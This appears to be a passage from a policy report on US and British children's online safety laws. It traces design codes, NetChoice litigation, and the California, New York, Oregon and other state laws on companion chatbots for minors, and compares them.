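Maryland passed its version, the Kids Code, in 2024. It was the first revised form of the California model to become law, according to Biometric Update's *Maryland age assurance lawsuit shows NetChoice digging in on First Amendment*. In *Challenge to Maryland's "Kid Code" Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Goldman describes a possible "California Effect", in which advocates seized on California's act as a template. Goldman is a fierce critic of these laws, but supporters also describe them spreading in much the same way. Nebraska and Vermont followed in 2025, and South Carolina became the fifth state in February 2026, by the count in Baird Holm's *NetChoice Continues Challenges Against State Social Media Design Laws* (2026).

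| State | Passed | In force | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2022 | In part, from April 2026 | Risk assessment, data-use limits and dark patterns ban blocked |
| Maryland | 2024 | Yes | NetChoice's lawsuit continuing |
| Nebraska | 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Amendment widening the scope in force from 17 July |
| Vermont | 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| South Carolina | 2026 | 5 February 2026 | Lawsuit pending, no block by June |

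These later states could learn from California's defeats in court. In *The Vermont Kids Code*, a legal comment to Vermont's legislature, Irwin (2024) argued that the state's bill would regulate how companies use children's data and design features such as autoplay, but not content. The comment refers to the California injunction and several other NetChoice lawsuits. The drafters were trying to keep the idea of a design code without the parts that had lost in court.

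South Carolina dropped the impact assessment, while Nebraska kept one through its general data privacy act, as Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy 2026* (2026) notes. Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina also avoided the phrases that the Ninth Circuit later found vague, according to *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* by EPIC, a privacy group that supported California in court. EPIC thinks California could repair its own act the same way, since "best interests" appears only in exceptions. Holland & Knight warns that the blocked terms do appear in other states' codes. Maryland's is one of them, though its legislature defined "best interests of children" by listing kinds of harm.

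South Carolina may also have replaced one set of disputed phrases with another. Its act requires "reasonable care" to prevent harms including "compulsive usage" and "severe emotional distress", according to Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026). By April, Holland & Knight listed "compulsive usage" among the terms that industry attacks as vague. The act also requires a public audit describing a service's design features and algorithms, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* (2026), which could draw the same complaint about forced speech as California's risk assessment. NetChoice sued four days after the governor signed the act, calling it an "unlawful censorship regime" in its complaint (NetChoice, 2026).

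In November 2025 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss NetChoice's lawsuit against the state's Kids Code, but the code stays in force while the case continues, according to Perkins Coie's *NetChoice Challenge of Maryland Kids Code Moves Forward*. In July 2026 the judge let NetChoice add a claim that the code burdens trade between states. NetChoice argues that websites may have to collect data on where users live or apply Maryland's rules beyond Maryland, according to MLex's *NetChoice can add commerce clause claim in Maryland Kids Code challenge* (2026). Applying Maryland's rules elsewhere would be much like the Brussels effect, except that in the United States a company can challenge the rule on those grounds.

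Appeals courts have recently been more favourable to related laws that restrict children's access to social media. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers three southeastern states, let Florida enforce its restrictions (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*) and rejected NetChoice's challenge to a similar Georgia law (Reason, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law*, 2026). But in February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law limiting minors' use of social media (Bissell, *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors*).

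Supporters of the codes, including Johnson (2026) in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, have taken the 2026 ruling as a drafting guide. Johnson advises Common Sense Media, which backed California's act in court, so this is an optimistic reading. But the ruling does suggest that specific duties, such as setting accounts to private by default, are safer in court than vague ones, such as serving children's well-being.

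### The same words in different legal systems

The phrase "best interests of the child" has caused little trouble in Britain, mostly for reasons outside the code's wording. Britain has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the source of the phrase, and the United States has not. The ICO can explain what it expects and gives companies free self-assessment tools. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for restricting speech. A company in California had no such regulator to consult, faced penalties for each affected child, and could ask a court to block the law before enforcement began.

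Britain and the United States differ most on risk assessments. In the My AI case, the British commissioner obtained a fuller assessment from Snap, while since 2023 American courts have blocked California from demanding a comparable document.

Countries with legal systems closer to Britain's have had an easier time adopting similar rules. In December 2021, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published 14 "Fundamentals" for handling children's data, which needed no new statute because they rest on the GDPR. In 2022 the commission fined Instagram €405 million, in part because the app had made some children's accounts public by default. Australia's approach is closer to Britain's. A 2024 amendment to its privacy law requires the national privacy regulator to write a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026, covering services that children are likely to use.

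### Did companies change their products?

The main evidence comes from *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (2024) by Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO. The Digital Futures for Children centre, which 5Rights runs jointly with the London School of Economics, commissioned the report to find out whether regulation works. Wood collected child safety and privacy changes that companies announced between 2017 and 2024. He also wrote to 50 companies for more information, and eight replied.

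Wood found 128 changes announced by Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*. There were 42 in 2021, the year the British code's transition period ended, compared with an average of about 16 a year. The changes that 5Rights considers most important include private accounts by default, limits on targeted advertising to children and changes to recommender systems, which choose what users see. Identity Week's *Metric of change by social media companies* reports that Wood thought it "reasonable to conclude" that legislation and regulation were driving the changes.

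That conclusion is plausible, but the peak cannot prove it, because these companies faced other pressures around 2021. Ireland had opened its inquiry into Instagram in 2020, the EU was negotiating its Digital Services Act, and in the autumn of 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on Instagram's effects on teenagers. Any of these might have produced some of the 42 changes. Wood also counted announcements, and a company that expects scrutiny has a reason to publicise changes it would have made anyway. The count also gives a new help page the same weight as a new default setting.

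The content of the changes is better evidence. The British code asks for default privacy and limits on profiling, and in July 2021, weeks before the deadline, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16. But it did so in many countries at once. Ideally, a researcher would compare changes to the apps of British children with changes to those of children where the code did not apply. When a company makes the same change worldwide, as Bradford's account of the Brussels effect describes, there is no such comparison group, so the effect is hardest to prove.

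If the British code did cause such changes, American children gained some of its protections while California's version was blocked in court. Companies can withdraw those protections when they choose, as Microsoft can with the GDPR rights it extended to customers outside Europe.

Wood's second study, published in 2026, covers 70 platforms, including AI chatbots, from 2024 to 2026. Its conclusions are less favourable than the first study's. In the 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children*, Wood credits regulation with some important changes but finds that it does not yet match the scale of the risks. Even the more favourable findings concern what companies did. Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* accepts that regulation can change what platforms do, but considers it unproven that children are safer, since companies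 may be learning to satisfy regulators while the risks persist.

The second study recommends stronger regulation of AI chatbots and compulsory child safety testing before launch, according to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*. A British or Australian regulator could build such testing on existing risk assessment duties. An American state would have to draft the requirement carefully, because California's blocked provision also made companies assess products for harm to children before launching them.

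## California and New York write the first US laws, then stricter ones

New York and California passed the first US companion chatbot laws in 2025, while California's design code was still in court. Those laws mostly require notices and crisis protocols. By the end of October 2026, both states had passed further laws that regulate how chatbots are designed, but the new rules do not take effect until 2027.

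### The laws of 2025

New York's law was part of Governor Kathy Hochul's budget and took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025). It covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, which *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* (Public.law) defines narrowly. The system must remember earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, ask emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A chatbot that never asks about feelings unprompted is not covered, even if its users become attached to it. The law also excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so general assistants may also be exempt.

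Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and its main duties began on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots based on what they can do. They must give human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which includes sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts productivity and technical tools only if people use them for nothing else, so OpenAI would have trouble claiming the exemption for ChatGPT.

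In New York, every user, adult or child, gets a notice that they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the notice must appear at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours after that. In California, an adult gets a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human.

A company that *knows* a Californian user is a minor has extra duties. It must tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct statements that the minor should engage in explicit conduct. Because the last duty covers only those two kinds of content, it might not apply to sexual conversations of the kind Megan Garcia alleged in her suit against Character.AI.

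Both states forbid companies to run a companion chatbot without a crisis protocol. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts in what users say and refer them to a crisis service. California also requires referrals, and its protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content. Companies there must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. The California Legislature's *SB 243* analysis describes an earlier draft that would have made companies count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide and submit to independent audits. Legislators dropped both requirements before passing the bill.

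California's and New York's laws impose similar duties on companies but create quite different legal exposure. *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins, finds that California's SB 243 tracks New York's requirements "fairly closely". But only the state attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go to a suicide prevention fund. California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees.

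### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill in 2025, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six behaviours. According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) analysis, these included encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in erotic conversation, and being excessively sycophantic, or putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety.

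The bill's test was hard to meet because a language model can produce almost any text, so its maker can rarely show that it is incapable of a given behaviour. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that companies could comply only by shutting out everyone under 18. It gave the example of a chatbot that offers weight-loss tips to a user without knowing that the user has an eating disorder. Newsom accepted much of this argument and vetoed the bill, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". In his veto message, he promised a new bill the next year that would build on SB 243.

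### Adam's Law

Newsom signed that bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Its official short title is Adam's Law, evidently after Adam Raine, the Californian teenager who died after long conversations with ChatGPT. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* lists Bauer-Kahan, Senator Steve Padilla (who wrote SB 243) and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks as the bill's authors.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets a company avoid its duties to minors by not knowing who they are. The company must either determine each user's age or give every user the main protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that apps will mostly rely on age signals from the user's device or app store. On the web, companies will have to meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, and the state's draft regulations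 for that law do not accept a user's own statement of age.

Treating every user as a child would be unattractive to most companies because the default settings for children are restrictive. The chatbot may not send push notifications or carry memories from one conversation to the next, though users aged 16 and over can reopen old conversations if the company does not build a lasting profile from them. A child can use the chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Adults on a service without age checks would have the same limits until the company learned they were adults, so in practice the law comes close to requiring age checks.

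A company that admits children must also take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from doing fourteen things, including claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The "reasonable measures" standard replaces the "not foreseeably capable" test that led Newsom to veto AB 1064. A company can still avoid most of these duties by excluding minors, since it then only has to check ages and publish how it does so. If enough companies do this, the result could still be the ban on children's use that Newsom feared.

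Before launching a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess how it might harm children physically, financially or psychologically, invade their privacy or discriminate against them. It must then reduce the risks it finds. The drafters defined psychological harm as severe and foreseeable harm to "a reasonable child". Six months earlier, the Ninth Circuit had criticised parts of the design code for referring to harm to "a child", which might have made a company liable for harm to just one. The new wording looks like an attempt to avoid that objection. But the law still requires companies to write down how their products might harm children, and the court kept a similar requirement in the design code blocked.

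The law restores the audits that legislators cut from SB 243. Companies must get an independent child safety audit by 2029 and every two years after that, and must publish a summary. Until 2032 the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The exemption almost certainly covers most dedicated companion apps, including Character.AI, whose winning bidder in bankruptcy offered a small fraction of that. The audits will therefore fall mainly on the makers of general assistants.

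According to the California Assembly's *SB 1119* analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill's prescriptive duties, the trade group TechNet to its overlap with SB 243, and American Innovators Network to the burden on startups. The enacted law addresses the overlap by deleting SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. Read literally, the statutes leave a six-month gap in which companies have no duty to remind children to take breaks.

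Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, double the amounts in California's design code. Children and parents can also sue, but only over actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. SB 243's $1,000 minimum does not apply to these claims, so a family that can prove an injury but only small losses would recover less than under SB 243.

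### New York's twelve forbidden features

Hochul reminded AI companies in November 2025 that New York's law was in force (WSHU, *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots*, 2025). In January 2026 she proposed disabling some chatbot features for children (Axios, *Spotlight on New York*, 2026), and Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced bill S9051 that month. The Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, 2026). Hochul signed the amended version, S9051B, on 28 October, during her re-election campaign. At the signing she shared a letter from a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

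The scope is much wider than in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that people can talk or write to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Customer service and research tools are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else. This wording covers ChatGPT, although Bot Mutiny, in *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), found no ruling or regulation applying the law to a specific product. A RAND study gives some support to the wider scope. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites its finding that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

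The law bars companies from providing twelve kinds of features to minors. The table lists them in the order they appear in the statute, each with the closest rule in Adam's Law.

| Forbidden in New York | Closest rule in California |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | No claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | No simulated romantic interest or claims of special understanding |
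| Personal opinions or emotional appeals | No appeals to spend money to keep the relationship |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No "excessive" flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | No encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago | Memory off unless a parent turns it on |
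| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical nature | Repeated notices that the chatbot is AI |
| Other features simulating companionship or deceiving minors that the attorney general adds by regulation | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | No encouragement of self-harm, disordered eating, drugs or alcohol |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | No discouraging a child from seeking help, and no encouraging concealment |
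| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks, and limits on time |
| Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

California requires reasonable measures against its listed behaviours, while New York forbids features that produce them "at any point" in a conversation. New York's rule leaves a company less room for error, and some of the terms are very broad. A chatbot might be engaging in flattery if it tells a twelve-year-old her essay is brilliant, or offering a personal opinion if it answers when she asks which of two poems it prefers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). American courts have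 already blocked parts of California's design code for vagueness, and terms like these could be challenged on the same grounds.

The law forbids offering the listed features to anyone until the company has used an approved method to check that the user is not a minor. A company that never checks must therefore remove the features for everybody, much as in California. The law also defines a "covered minor" as a user the company has "actual knowledge" is under 18, which on its own seems to reward companies for not checking ages. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, an employers' group's memo on an earlier version, called these two provisions contradictory and argued that the bill would in effect ban minors from useful tools.

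Until the attorney general issues regulations, a company can take a user's word about age only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that does not rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires the company to keep it.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The original bill also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50, but the final text does not. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the statute, though Bot Mutiny noticed one news report that gave the date as 1 June.

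### What the two states took from each other

The best evidence of borrowing is the legislature's analysis of AB 1064, which states that the bill drew its definition of a companion chatbot from New York's 2025 law "to promote regulatory uniformity". Such official acknowledgements are rare. The governor vetoed the bill, however, and Adam's Law uses the definition from SB 243 instead.

AB 1064 influenced New York more. The last of its six behaviours was optimising engagement "in a manner that supersedes" the chatbot's safety guardrails, and S9051B forbids outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede" those guardrails. "Supersede" is an odd verb here, and two drafters would be unlikely to choose it independently. Common Sense Media sponsored AB 1064 and then worked with Gonzalez and the attorney general's office on S9051, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen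 Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) praised the New York bill for being written by lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". A shared drafter probably brought the clause to New York after a veto stopped it in California.

New York's new definition also uses Californian wording. Like SB 243, it contains the phrase "artificial intelligence system with a natural language interface", followed later by "responses to user inputs". The AB 1064 analysis uses similar language, so New York's drafters may have worked from either bill. They left out "human-like" and the test of social needs, the parts that made SB 243 a law about companionship.

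The rest of New York's list comes partly from its 2025 law, which used memory and unprompted emotional questions to help define a companion chatbot. In 2026 the state kept much of that wording and banned those features for minors.

### Do the leaders regulate in steps?

Leading states seem to regulate in steps, so a state that copied their first laws may already be behind. S9051 appeared less than three months after New York's earlier law took effect, and Newsom signed Adam's Law eleven months after SB 243. Gluck also sees a shift from disclosure and crisis protocols to rules on design.

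Neither state, though, adopted stricter rules because of what it had learned from its first law. The first annual crisis reports under California's SB 243 are not due until July 2027. California's legislature also passed the mild bill and the strict one in the same session, and the stricter rules came later only because the governor vetoed the strict bill. New York's new law leaves its 2025 law in place, so adults keep the notices and crisis protocol they already had.

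The claim that copying states now lag is partly right. LaCasse counts twelve states that had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, and any that copied SB 243's duties towards known minors will have provisions that California deletes in January. But some states did not wait for California and New York. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires age estimation for publicly available conversational AI, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same techniques to satisfy both Colorado and California. States can also act without a new chatbot law. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their ordinary consumer protection laws.

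Other states could model their laws on either California's or New York's when legislatures reconvene in 2027, according to Gluck. A chatbot that complies with one state's law will not always comply with the other's. In California, a parent will be able to turn on a chatbot's memory so that it can ask a child about an illness the child mentioned a week earlier. In New York, using that information would be unlawful even if the parent agreed.

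## One Oregon bill and its copies in other states

Oregon's legislators built their 2026 chatbot law from the first such laws in New York and California. At about the same time, six other states considered bills with similar structures, and most of them shared changes that suited large technology companies. Google publicly supported three of the six.

### How Oregon combined two laws

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines an "artificial intelligence companion" using New York's 2025 test of memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue. Its duties mostly follow California's SB 243, including a crisis protocol and reminders every three hours for children to take a break. It also follows SB 243 in giving people the right to sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law firm Miller Nash, in *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, says that Oregon and Washington both modified SB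 243 so that companies post their crisis referral figures online instead of sending them to a state agency.

Oregon also added duties of its own. They apply when a company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is a minor, a stricter test than SB 243's, which requires actual knowledge. The company must then take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in the child or emotional dependence on them, offering rewards meant to prolong use, or sending messages that simulate loneliness or abandonment when the child wants to leave.

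Legislators softened the bill by replacing an outright ban on chatbots passing for human with a duty to take "reasonable steps" against it, as an earlier version in the records of the Oregon Legislative Assembly shows. Nobody testified publicly against the bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026). It passed the Senate by 26 votes to 1 and the House by 52 to 0, according to JD Supra's *Oregon SB 1546* (2026). The governor signed it on 31 March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) rates its scope as narrower than California's or Washington's, because it defines companions by their behaviour and has more exemptions.

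### Six similar bills and three changes

In *Six states, one playbook* (March 2026), the AI news site Transformer identified similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. These bills differed from Oregon's in three ways.

All of these bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Oregon exempts smart speakers, video game characters and software used only for tasks such as customer service. Those exemptions mostly depend on what the product does, but the new exemption depended on where a company put the chatbot, so a law could cover a conversation in a dedicated app and not the same conversation inside a social network. Critics pointed out that this exemption might free Meta and Google from most of the rules.

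The bills also limited private lawsuits, and the most restrictive allowed only the state attorney general to enforce the law. Business groups have long argued that allowing private lawsuits encourages frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that attorneys general may not have enough staff and often have to ask for more money.

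The last change was to when a company owes children extra protection. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that the user was a minor. Arizona's gave extra protection only to "an account holder who is a minor", so a 14-year-old who used a chatbot without registering would have had none. Jaisimha called such wording a "technical loophole".

The bills changed again as they went through the legislatures. The table compares the March versions with the position on 1 September, as described in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* by Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), lawyers at DLA Piper.

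| Bill | March 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB 1263 | Exempted chatbots inside other services | Law passed, with a duty to estimate users' ages |
| Hawaii SB 3001 | Same exemption, and a narrow test for knowing a user's age | Law in force, with no exemptions |
| Arizona HB 2311 | Same exemption, and protection only for account holders | Vetoed by Governor Katie Hobbs |
| Georgia SB 540 | No such exemption | Law passed, with a limited duty to estimate ages |
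| Nebraska LB 1185 | Same exemption, and stuck in committee | State has a chatbot law, in force from 2027 |
| Idaho SB 1297 | Same exemption | State has a chatbot law, in force from 2027 |

The bills were more alike in March than the resulting laws are. Hawaii dropped the exemption that critics disliked most. Colorado now requires "commercially reasonable" methods of estimating age, which largely removes the advantage of not knowing how old users are. Georgia requires such methods only in proportion to the risk that a user will reach sexually explicit features. Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska also cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", a much wider definition than Oregon's.

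Calling these bills copies of Oregon's law is slightly misleading. Nebraska's bill had been in committee since 18 February, the day before Oregon's Senate first passed SB 1546, and Georgia's Senate passed its bill on 6 March, one day after Oregon's final vote. The sponsors cannot have been learning from the success of a law that did not yet exist. They may have copied the Oregon bill while it was pending, or the drafters in all seven states may have worked from the same earlier text.

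### Google's part in the bills

Google spoke in favour of the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, according to Transformer, and its representative proposed changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing on 18 March. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill* goes further and says that Google's lobbyists wrote Colorado's bill. In September, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies were trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products.

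Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen any model bill and that Google asked lawmakers everywhere for the same individual provisions. He also denied that the tests for whether a company knows a user's age favored the industry. He argued that Hawaii's test might force companies to check ages or collect more data about how people behave. Representative Sean Camacho, who sponsored Colorado's bill, told The Colorado Sun that it included parts of laws from states including California, Maine and New York.

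Bagchi's account fits the evidence about as well as a secret model bill does. If one company asks six legislatures for the same clauses, the bills will look alike even if nobody hands over a complete text. Either way, the similarity came at least partly from a company active in several states. The claim that Google wrote a whole bill has weaker support, since it comes from a campaign group that opposed the bill. Counting the exact phrases that the exemptions share, as researchers did with school guidance on AI, would be a better test.

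Colorado's bill also divided its likely supporters. According to the Tech Oversight Project, the bill's most prominent opponent was Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide after using AI chatbots. The Senate vote was 24 to 11, far closer than Oregon's.

Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, worries that weak laws will last because legislators will think "they fixed the problem". California and New York are evidence against this, since both passed much stricter laws about a year after their first ones. But campaigners for stricter rules were best organised in those two states, so Hiner's prediction may hold better elsewhere.

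### The rival model bills

Campaign groups have been offering lawmakers texts of their own, and they are much more open about it.

The consumer and privacy groups EPIC, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America published their own bill in January 2026. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) covers every chatbot and users of all ages. A company would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine before the first reply, every hour after that, and whenever they ask. It could not use conversations to target advertising, or train its models on what minors type. It would be liable for any injury the chatbot caused, even if it had taken all reasonable care. Users could claim $5,000 for each breach of the privacy rules.

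The bill has square brackets where a state can insert its own details, and the drafters offer to help adapt it. They wrote the text with industry lawsuits in mind and reused wording from existing laws and bills where they could. That reuse makes the bill's influence hard to trace, because if one of its phrases turns up in a state law, the phrase in both may come from an older statute.

The *Model State Law* from Public Citizen, another consumer group, is shorter and concerns only children. It would bar companies from offering minors three "human-like" features: simulated feelings, simulated relationships, and nudges to come back for emotional support. Companies would have to verify ages, but could offer a chatbot without these features to children and to anyone who did not verify. The attorney general could seek penalties of $2,500 or $7,500 per violation, the same amounts as in California's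 design code, and families could also sue. An accompanying note recommends introducing the rules gradually, because abrupt changes to chatbots have set off mental health crises in dependent users. Few other proposals address children who already use a companion when the law takes effect. Beller (2025) says in *Regulating AI in the States* that Public Citizen is helping lawmakers in nearly every state with AI legislation.

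The most demanding proposal on testing comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. Its *Safe AI for Kids Act* would require a chatbot open to minors to pass an evaluation before its public release. An outside evaluator chosen by the state would test the chatbot's effects on mental health, its handling of data and the risk of sexual or financial exploitation. Companies would owe children a duty of care, and injured families could sue. Megan Garcia, who has told her son's story to legislators in several places, also endorses the proposal.

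These proposals rely more on private lawsuits than the bills Google supported do, and they make companies responsible for more users or more kinds of harm. Their weakness is that courts may block them. A state that tests what chatbots say to children and then decides which ones may be released would probably face the objection that has kept California's risk assessments blocked since 2023. The Future of Life Institute can reply that states already test products for safety, and the People-First bill makes the same analogy when it compares chatbots to phone chargers and airbags. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are more like a product or speech.

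None of the three has become the standard American text. Tobey and colleagues find that the state laws broadly share four things: disclosure, extra protection for minors, crisis protocols, and limits on chatbots that present themselves as licensed professionals. The People-First bill has a version of each except the crisis protocol. The four do not include the bill's strict liability or testing by the state.

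Connecticut's law is a better example of borrowed text. It forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services. This test is almost the same as the one in California's AB 1064, which Governor Newsom had vetoed, and it covers some of the same behaviour.

### How alike the laws are

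In June 2026 MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, saw a "growing consensus" among the states. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) says that twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws, though it names only eleven. They fall into three groups by how often a chatbot must remind users that it is not human:

| Reminder rule | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
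| Every three hours, for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

One way to measure agreement is to compare every state with every other, which gives 55 pairs for eleven states. The group of five contains 10 pairs with the same rule, the group of four contains 6, and the group of two contains 1, so 17 of the 55 pairs match, or 31%. That is close to the minimum for eleven states divided among three rules, since the most even split (4, 4 and 3) would still produce 15 matching pairs. However, all eleven states require a crisis protocol, so all 55 pairs match on that question.

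The gap between 31% and 100% partly reflects how finely the comparison divides each rule. According to MultiState, Connecticut and Rhode Island extend their crisis protocols to violence or harm to others, while Georgia and Washington extend theirs to eating disorders. If those count as two separate rules and the other seven states form a third group, only 23 of the 55 pairs of states match, or 42%. With a broader comparison, all the pairs match on reminders too, because all eleven states make companies remind children at least every three hours.

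The bills in the Oregon group (Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon) began with much the same structure, but their reminder rules match only slightly more often than those of all eleven states. Four of the group's ten pairs of states have the same rule, or 40%, compared with 31% of pairs among all eleven.

These figures describe June 2026 and are already going out of date. Hawaii's governor had not signed its bill then, but Hawaii is now the twelfth state on the list that Tobey and colleagues drew up on 1 September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by that date, and the other nine take effect in 2027. California will delete its three-hour reminder on 1 January, which will change its place in the table. The list leaves out states with narrower rules. New Hampshire, for example, has made it a child endangerment offence for a chatbot to encourage a child to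 self-harm, according to the ABA Journal.

### Consensus or patchwork

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reviewed the same legislation two months after MultiState and warned of a coming "patchwork". Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills and argued that they would make compliance harder but do little to protect children. By November the Future of Privacy Forum, in its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), counted nearly 126 bills in 37 states and called the rules companies face "increasingly fragmented".

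Part of the disagreement arises because Ambrose and the Forum count bills, most of which will never pass, while MultiState counts laws. Many of the more unusual bills are likely to fail, so counting bills exaggerates the variety of rules companies will face.

Some of the remaining differences are easier for companies to handle than others. A company that reminds children every hour and adults every three hours would satisfy the reminder rules of all eleven states. Differences in scope are harder to resolve this way, because a company has to know whether a law covers its product before it can decide anything else. Differences over age are also harder. Colorado expects companies to estimate users' ages, while most of the other states' rules apply only when a company knows or has reason to know that a user is a minor. A company that took Colorado's approach nationwide would comply with more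 of the laws but collect more data about all its users.

ITIF also objects to what the laws contain. Ambrose advises against time limits, age checks for all users and rules that target sycophancy, and California or New York has adopted each of these in some form. If every state adopted an identical copy of California's newest law, the patchwork would end, but ITIF would still object. Ambrose would prefer Congress to require a "child flag" that parents can set once on a device and that apps and websites must respect.

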